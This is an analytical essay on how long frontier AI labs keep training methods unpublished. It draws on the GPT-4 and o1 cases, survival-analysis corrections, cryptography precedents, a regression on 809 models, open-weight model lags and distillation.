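Buck says that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's documents support this. OpenAI wrote that it had been working on the model and its deployment since early August 2022, and that it began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 models that month. It also reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch, and testing some earlier checkpoints before that.

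On the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft said that its Bing chatbot, which it had opened to some users in February, was already running on the model. The first product using GPT-4 therefore came out about five weeks before the announcement, which makes the model's release date ambiguous.

Apart from testing, OpenAI had a reason to wait because it worried that launching the model would speed up competitors. It asked expert forecasters how the launch's timing and publicity would affect this. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI released the model without that extra delay.

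By late November 2026, more than four years after it had a working model, OpenAI had still not published GPT-4's architecture. Unconfirmed reports in 2023 described a mixture-of-experts model with well over a trillion parameters. If they are right, the technique was not new, since Google researchers had published a large mixture-of-experts language model in 2017. In that case, OpenAI kept secret that it had made the technique work at that scale, and how. Outsiders can therefore read about a technique for years without knowing that the best model uses it.

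One of GPT-4's safety techniques became public much faster. To train the model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, OpenAI gave a GPT-4 classifier a written rubric with categories such as "a refusal in the desired style" and "a safe answer that is not a refusal". The classifier rewarded the model for refusing prompts known to be harmful and answering prompts known to be safe. OpenAI outlined this method in the system card on launch day, with sample instructions, and published a full paper in July 2024. The outline probably came a few months after OpenAI first used the method, because it couldn't have used a GPT-4 classifier before it had GPT-4. Google DeepMind had already described a related method in September 2022.

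### Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

Google researchers showed in a 2022 paper that prompting a model to write out a chain of thought improved its answers. Developers later used reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning this way.

In November 2023 Reuters and other outlets reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. The reports relied on unnamed sources and didn't explain the method. Buck treats Q* as an early version of o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024, and so says that OpenAI kept the advance secret for ten months. That figure counts from the date of the leak and assumes that Q* and o1 were the same line of work. OpenAI had probably started earlier, since the project already had results when it leaked.

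DeepSeek published an important part of the method before o1 came out. Its DeepSeekMath paper of February 2024 introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for GPT-4, normally needs a second model to estimate how good each answer is likely to be. GRPO removes the need for this second model by having the model being trained answer the same question several times and comparing the answers with one another.

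Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the right answers a score of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

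When OpenAI released o1, it said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to think. These hints were useful but not detailed enough to reproduce the method. The first adequate description of how to train such a model was DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025, published four months after o1's release and 14 months after the first reports of Q*.

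A few days after the R1 paper, Mark Chen of OpenAI wrote on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Although he had an interest in pointing out that OpenAI found them first, his remark is good evidence that DeepSeek's description matched at least part of what OpenAI had done, because he could compare the two and most readers couldn't. By writing "some", he also implied that DeepSeek had missed other ideas or that OpenAI had used different ones.

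Whether R1 was fully independent depends on where its training data came from. Scientific American cited media reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told its peer reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though the underlying model had probably absorbed AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, said he couldn't be completely sure, but he thought other labs' replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without such copying.

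The description also came in stages. The peer-reviewed version, published in September 2025, added details about the kinds of training data and about safety at reviewers' request. By then, other researchers were already applying the method to subjects beyond mathematics and coding.

Buck adds that he has heard OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about this kind of training. If so, that mistake caused part of the delay, since nobody at OpenAI would have hurried to publish something they thought was common knowledge.

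### Cases that are still open

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it had first used "character training", which shapes traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, on its Claude 3 models, released that March. It outlined the process, in which Claude generates and ranks its own training examples, but didn't publish the details. Buck says very little is publicly known about how frontier companies do character training. He thinks this might matter for safety, since the effect of the training could depend on how a lab combines it with reinforcement learning meant to improve ability.

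*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, reports OpenAI's internal measurements of pre-training progress but not the methods behind them. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 3 is like choosing among three equally likely options. Its logarithm is the loss, the same metric that OpenAI predicted for GPT-4. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

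*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 against their release dates. All the models were tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

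Outsiders learned of the change about nine months after it began in February 2026. OpenAI must have known earlier, because it measures a model before releasing it. The curve doesn't show how much of the change came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, and a company could publish one every month without describing any techniques.

The table puts the cases side by side. "Rumour" marks dates for which no company has given official support.

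| Case | First internal use | Product release | First adequate public description | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing data and model size | Before March 2022 at OpenAI and Anthropic (rumour) | DeepMind never released Chinchilla | March 2022, by DeepMind | Partial, April 2024 |
| GPT-4's architecture | By August 2022 | February 2023, in Bing | None by November 2026; unofficial accounts from 2023 (rumour) | Impossible to confirm |
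| GPT-4's rubric-based rewards | Between mid-2022 and March 2023 | February or March 2023 | Outline in March 2023, full paper in July 2024 | Related method from DeepMind, September 2022 |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of thought | By November 2023 (rumour) | September 2024, as o1 | January 2025, by DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own work, according to Chen; other labs during 2025 |
| Anthropic's character training | By March 2024 | March 2024, in Claude 3 | Outline only, June 2024 | Impossible to compare with Anthropic's version |
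| Causes of OpenAI's faster fall in loss | By February 2026 | From February 2026 | None; OpenAI published the loss figures in November 2026 | None |

Five or six cases are too few to support an average delay, especially since people remember these ones because they were dramatic. The originating lab gave the first adequate description only in the safety row, unless DeepMind counts as the originator of the Chinchilla finding. A competitor gave outsiders the first adequate description of reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

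### Why published cases understate the delay

An average of the delays for published techniques leaves out the techniques that are still secret, which tend to have the longest delays. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how long patients live after a treatment, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. If a patient has lived for five years so far, the survival time is at least five years, and statisticians call such a record censored. In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses censored records instead of discarding them.

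In a hypothetical set of ten techniques, labs published six after 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 16 months. The other four are still unpublished after 5, 9, 12 and 20 months. The median delay for the published six is 7 months.

For each month in which a lab published a technique, the Kaplan–Meier method takes the techniques that were still secret and under observation just before that month and calculates the share that stayed secret. Multiplying these shares up to a given month estimates the chance that a technique remains unpublished beyond it.

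| Months since first use | Techniques still secret and under observation | Published in that month | Share remaining secret | Chance of a longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 57% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43% |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 21% |

Seven techniques remain in the calculation at six months. Labs had published two by then, and the unpublished technique that is five months old has dropped out because nobody knows yet whether it will stay unpublished for six months. It still counted in the calculations for months 3 and 4. The chance of a longer delay first falls below half at 10 months, so the corrected median is 10 months, not 7. Counting the four unpublished techniques as published today would give 8.5 months, which is still too low.

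The method assumes a technique that drops out of the calculation is as likely to be published in the following months as the others that have stayed secret for as long. This assumption is probably wrong. If labs withhold the most valuable techniques, the four unpublished ones are the least likely to appear soon, and the true median is longer than 10 months.

The data leave out techniques that no outsider has heard of. Q*, for example, became publicly known only because someone talked to reporters. Suppose labs have four such techniques, which they have used for 7, 11, 15 and 24 months. Including them would raise the median to 16 months. Outsiders can't make this correction, because the Kaplan–Meier method requires knowing at least that each technique exists and when it was first used.

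Negative results are especially likely to be missing from public papers. A company has little reason to write a paper about a method it has stopped expecting to work, and no product launch shows when its expectations changed. Buck believes that OpenAI staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not by itself produce massive gains in ability, which he says would have been useful to know.

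Delays also look shorter for recent techniques, because the slowest ones haven't been published yet. If a lab first used a technique in January 2026 and it was public by November 2026, the delay was at most ten months, while a technique from 2022 could have taken more than four years to become public and still be in the data. Comparing published techniques from the two years would make delays seem to have fallen sharply, even if labs had become more secretive. It would be fairer to compare the share of each year's techniques that became public within, say, ten months, but that again requires knowing how many techniques there were, including unpublished ones.

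### Secrets that cryptography later opened

Cryptography had a similar split between secret and public research, and some of the secret work has since become public.

Traditional ciphers require the sender and receiver to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without one. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method that relies on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers someone has multiplied together. GCHQ kept it secret. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method at MIT, and it became public in 1977, about four years after Cocks found it. GCHQ didn't reveal its earlier work until December 1997, 24 years after his discovery.

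The other technique, differential cryptanalysis, took longer to become public. It is a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a known way and tracking what happens to the difference. IBM's designers knew about it by 1974, while working on the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and they chose the cipher's internal tables to resist it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the IBM design, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about it, and said they had kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency because the attack would work against many other ciphers.

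The tables in the DES cipher had been public since the 1970s, but the reason for choosing them had not, and some outsiders suspected that the government had hidden a weakness in them. Biham and Shamir found that even small changes to the tables could make the cipher much easier to break. Similarly, anyone can now inspect the design of an open-weight model, but not the experiments behind it.

Outsiders rediscovered GCHQ's and IBM's cryptographic ideas years before either organization admitted to having had them. The same happened with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, though much faster. A historian estimating cryptography's delays in 1985 would have missed both cryptographic cases, because nobody outside knew that GCHQ or IBM had the ideas first. These are also only the cases that governments and companies chose to reveal, so the typical secret may have lasted longer.

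AI labs probably can't keep secrets for as long as GCHQ did. Their staff move between competitors, official secrets laws don't normally cover their work, and several companies are trying to solve the same problems at once. But a mathematician could rediscover public-key methods with pencil and paper, whereas few universities could test whether a training technique works on thousands of GPUs. AI techniques are therefore more likely to become public through a rival company than through academics, but that depends on the rival publishing them.

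### Whether delays are getting shorter

For a while, competition shortened the delay between training a model and releasing it. Buck thinks that companies now tend to release models soon after training and testing them, and that OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4, without losing ground to competitors. He also notes that Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after deploying it internally, although it didn't plan to release the model at the time.

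These examples describe how soon outsiders learn what a model can do. Anthropic's test results said little about how it had trained Mythos. The intervals don't form a trend because they start at different points. The seven months for GPT-4 run from the end of pre-training, the ten months for o1 from a press leak, and the one month for Mythos from internal deployment. The examples also don't show that labs describe their methods any sooner, and rules like Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers would delay those descriptions.

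Reports from November 2026 suggest that even the shorter delay before release is growing again. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. People at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, or whether to train new ones at all.

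Mills relies on anonymous sources, who were describing models, not training techniques. OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back models even if that had downsides, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither company's reply suggests that releases are about to speed up.

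A technique used only in internal models would leave outsiders with fewer clues than one used in a released model. When OpenAI released o1, competitors learned that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale, and they could compare their own attempts with o1. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek already had GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so it might have built R1 without o1's example, but knowing that an approach works must make it easier to justify the cost of trying it.

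One proposal is to offer the strongest models only through particular applications. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a summary of Mills's report, lists enterprise, scientific and mathematical uses. Customers would receive an answer or finished work, with little opportunity to probe the model. Buck had expected something similar because applications have higher profit margins than direct access to a model. He also expects a company whose AI systems speed up its own research to pull ahead, feel less pressure to release, and become more opaque.

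Unreleased models leave some traces. Mills mentions an Anthropic mathematician who used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results. Unreleased models also carried out the Hugging Face attack. Events like these show that the techniques behind a model's abilities were first used no later than a certain date, but not what those techniques were.

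Delays also depend on how many capable companies still publish. If each publishing rival has a 3% chance every month of finding and describing a given secret technique, two such rivals give it an even chance of becoming public within about 11 months. With only one, reaching an even chance takes about 23 months. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed may therefore have lengthened the delay for techniques that other companies invented, and the delay would grow more if DeepSeek stopped publishing.

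The delay before methods become public is probably getting longer, although nobody can measure it. OpenAI went against this trend by publishing loss figures that include an internal model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for sharing them despite the real downside for the company, and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo saying it had shared more than Anthropic. He also quoted a METR staff member who thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If so, the figures reflect techniques that OpenAI was already using when it published them but has not described.

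## How much the unpublished methods are worth

A long publication delay doesn't prove that a technique is valuable. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, yet several competitors overtook the model. Outsiders have tried to judge what unpublished methods are worth by comparing hundreds of models statistically, by measuring how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, and by asking people with contacts inside the labs.

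### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of the difference in test scores came from training compute and how much from better methods, including methods specific to one company, which they call its "secret sauce". Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and they adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. They fitted this equation:

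log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The log-odds of a score y are ln(y / (1 − y)), which is 0 for a score of 50% and about −0.85 for 30%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 30% to about 49%. The period term measures progress that all developers shared. The developer term measures how far a company's models scored above or below what their compute and release date predict, and the model term is whatever remains.

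Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts the term to a multiple of compute. The term for the last period is 0.69, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last period.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and developer effects 14%. Differences between individual models accounted for 47%, and shared progress for the rest. The developer share rose as high as 34% when Mertens and colleagues looked only at major companies.

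Compute mattered more for the best models. The top score rose from 30.2% in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7, the developer effect 0.3 and the model effect −1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of frontier performance. The changes in log-odds are easier to interpret than this percentage, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero from which to measure a share.

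Methods mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and company methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the drop. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others.

### What the regression can't separate

The figure of 61 compares companies with a group of small developers, many of them non-profits. The table converts the published developer effects into multiples of compute. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors, with 0.79 taken as exact.

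| Developer | Compute efficiency relative to small developers | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times | 0.6 to 8 |
| Google | About 6 times | 2 to 19 |
| Anthropic | About 9 times | 0.2 to 380 |
| OpenAI | About 10 times | 0.2 to 550 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 times | 37 to 99 |
| Nvidia | About 61 times | 41 to 92 |

The regression produces clear estimates only for companies that published their models. For OpenAI and Anthropic, whose unpublished methods outsiders most want to value, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out either a huge advantage or none.

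The two companies with the largest advantages, Microsoft and Nvidia, were fairly open about how they got them and described their methods in papers. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models. Nvidia made its Minitron models by cutting parts out of a larger trained model and training what was left to imitate the original. The regression uses 10^21.4 operations for Minitron 4B, enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure almost certainly leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Some of the advantage attributed to secret methods therefore comes from published ones, and some of the apparent efficiency probably comes from uncounted compute.

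Outsiders have to estimate the compute used to train closed models, and any error in the estimate distorts the developer effect. If they overstate the compute of all a company's models eightfold, its methods look eight times worse than they are. GPT-4.5 may be an example. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Nvidia H100 chips running at 35% of their top speed would perform only about 5 × 10²⁶, even with the largest cluster and longest run in Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. The large negative model effect for GPT-4.5 could mean that OpenAI used its compute inefficiently, or that Mertens and colleagues' compute estimate is too high.

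The choice of Llama 2 as the first frontier model is also odd, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, while Llama 2 70B scores 113. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Measured from GPT-4, compute grew about 190-fold by GPT-4.5, not 5,000-fold, or about 24-fold using the lower estimate for GPT-4.5. Compute would still have contributed more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, but by much less.

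The sample also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't cover the compute that such models use while answering. OpenAI's method for training o1 is probably the best-known algorithmic secret of the period. Mertens and colleagues report that when these models are included, compute explains less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, before most of the later work on reasoning models and agents.

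Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Compute still dominated at the frontier, with a share of about 75%, but shared progress was equivalent to 11 times the compute instead of 7.5, and company methods mattered somewhat more. A benchmark of long programming tasks might shift the balance further away from compute, but nobody has run the regression on one.

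The regression also gives each developer the same effect for the whole period. If a lab had a valuable technique for ten months before everyone copied it, the regression would spread the gain across the model effects and shared progress. The method is therefore better at identifying consistently efficient companies than at estimating the value of individual secrets.

### How far behind open-weight models are

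If closed labs had much better methods, open-weight models should trail theirs by a long way. Epoch AI measures this lag for each date by taking the best open-weight model so far and finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Between January and May 2026 the lag averaged four months, or 8 ECI points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

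Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up is lenient. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model needed the higher score outright, the average lag in 2026 would be six months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hacking skills of AI models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the second comparison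 weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

| Measured by | Models or period | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
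| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The hacking figures from AISI and Epoch AI come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag grew during 2026. AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In a US government assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

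Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between open and closed models repeatedly widens when a lab jumps ahead with a new method, then narrows as competitors work out what it did and copy it. They found that open developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first public version of o1, but 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, both from late 2025. The analysts chose the models and benchmarks themselves, and acknowledge that public benchmarks are easy to train for. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still preferred Fable for their own work.

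All these lags probably understate the difference in ability. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. The lags are also measured between release dates, and a closed lab may have finished its model months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues suggest that about 114 days could have passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable. Open developers also hold models back for testing, so release delays shorten the measured lag only by the difference between the two delays.

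### Distillation and the gap in methods

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer can collect thousands of worked solutions from a closed model and train its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gains much of the ability without learning how the closed lab produced it, so the two models can perform similarly even though their developers' methods still differ greatly.

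DeepSeek's R1 shows how much ability can pass between models this way. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models that Alibaba had released. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
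| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distilling R1 into a 7-billion-parameter model took about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, a tiny amount compared with the trillions of tokens that developers use for pre-training. The smaller model kept most of R1's mathematical ability but lost much more of its scientific ability, so the benefit depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute.

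Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation. If the exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total 160 billion tokens, 40 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

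The lag in benchmark scores therefore reflects the developers' methods, their compute, and what they took from each other's models, which are hard to separate. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's ECI in January 2026, nearly matching the 150 that GPT-5 scored in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and, much less confidently, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, or about 11 times as many.

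Something made up for that difference. If distillation accounted for a factor of 5, Moonshot's own methods would have to be about 2.3 times as efficient as the ones OpenAI used for GPT-5. If it accounted for a factor of 20, they would be only a little over half as efficient. Tuning for public benchmarks could also explain some of the difference. Outsiders don't know how much Moonshot distilled, or whether it did so for this model, so they can't tell whose methods were better.

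Developers can only distil models they can use. If labs keep their strongest models internal, as some employees have discussed, open developers will have to rely more on their own methods. If their lag then increased sharply, that would suggest distillation had been hiding a large gap in methods, although losing a target to aim at and the reassurance that it could be reached could also contribute to the increase.

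### Two and a half months

In May 2026 Buck tried to value inside information by imagining a choice between a job at a frontier lab, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball showing him everything he would otherwise learn over the next few months. He guessed that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead.

Buck's judgement is informal, and he says he is not very sure of it. He reports a similar median view among the lab employees he has asked, but doesn't say how many he asked, and would like somebody to run a proper survey. The same job would probably be worth a good deal more than 2.5 months to an academic who lacks his contacts and only reads papers.

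Buck was also asking about information that helps with "making AI go well", not with building a better model. He thinks the most valuable inside knowledge concerns how labs train models to be safe and how their staff respond to warning signs. He puts algorithms and architecture last, partly because he thinks most architecture changes since GPT-1 hardly matter for safety. A method that cut training costs by a third might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a lab but almost nothing by his measure.

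Buck thinks labs have little secret sauce, but mainly because open-weight models aren't far behind, so his estimate isn't independent support for that view. He notes that distillation makes open developers' algorithms look closer to the frontier than they are. A commenter on his post had the impression that labs had kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that ideas moved between labs much more easily than from labs to open developers. The commenter couldn't reconcile this with a small lag. Perhaps distillation helped open models more than Buck implied, open models weren't that good, or the secrets didn't matter much.

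A little evidence supports the commenter's first impression. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had its own reasoning model working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. The first adequate public description took four months. If the rumour is right, a secret can stop giving one lab an advantage over another long before the public learns it.

Buck expects the 2.5 months to shrink at first, as labs release models sooner, and perhaps to grow a lot if one lab pulls ahead. He also warns that the amount of progress in a month varies. In OpenAI's pre-training figures, log-perplexity falls by about 0.03 in 2.5 months at the rate since early 2026, which would have taken about 18 months at the earlier rate. An insider with the same lead in months could therefore now know far more that outsiders don't.

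### Many small advantages

A few months' lead in methods can still be worth a lot of money. At the rate of progress RAND cites, a rival using methods 2.5 months old would have to spend about $620 million to match a $500 million training run.

A lab's lead can come from many small improvements rather than one discovery. If a lab has 24 unpublished improvements that each make training 3% more efficient, and the gains multiply, it needs only about half as much compute as a team without them. Each improvement alone would be too minor to leak to the press, and perhaps too minor for a paper. Many would be fixes like the ones the Solar Open team made to number formats and padding.

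Comparisons between frontier labs can miss this kind of advantage. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each had 24 such improvements, not necessarily the same ones. Neither would have an edge, but a university team with none of them would need twice as much compute to match either lab.

Mertens and colleagues' regression would also attribute some of the gains from this work to compute. They calculate compute from a model's parameters and training tokens, so it measures the arithmetic used in training, not the number of chips the company owned. Meta estimates that a lab that restarts only the failed part of a 100,000-GPU cluster could train on nearly twice as many tokens in the same time. The regression would count that whole gain as more compute.

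Multiplying small gains together overstates their combined effect, however. Two fixes for the same idle processors overlap, and an improvement found on a small model can disappear on a large one. Engineers also spend a lot of time fixing problems caused by their own software, which only helps a lab catch up with its rivals. Every competent team probably works out many of the unpublished improvements for itself.

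The evidence fits a moderate advantage for frontier labs better than an enormous one. If their unpublished methods were equivalent to having 100 times more compute, open developers would find it very hard to stay within a year of them, even with distillation. A factor of two to five is easy to reconcile with all the evidence above. A factor of ten is also possible, but harder to reconcile.

### What the size of the advantage implies about the work

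A small advantage from unpublished methods would make it less likely that labs are hiding a whole family of powerful techniques. Their hidden work could still differ from public work, though. For example, if every frontier lab privately solves the problems of running huge clusters, none gains an advantage over the others.

A lab could build a large lead by running hundreds of routine ablations well, each yielding a few percent. In that case, tasks from public papers and logs would be reasonable stand-ins for the unpublished ones, even though the unpublished results were worth a great deal.

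Public tasks would be much worse stand-ins if most of the value came from a few decisions about what to try, such as OpenAI's early bet on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Suppose a lab completes 100 tasks in a year, and five of them produce half of its improvement. An AI system that can do 63 of the other 95 tasks, and none of those five, would succeed at 63% of the tasks but deliver only about a third of the improvement.
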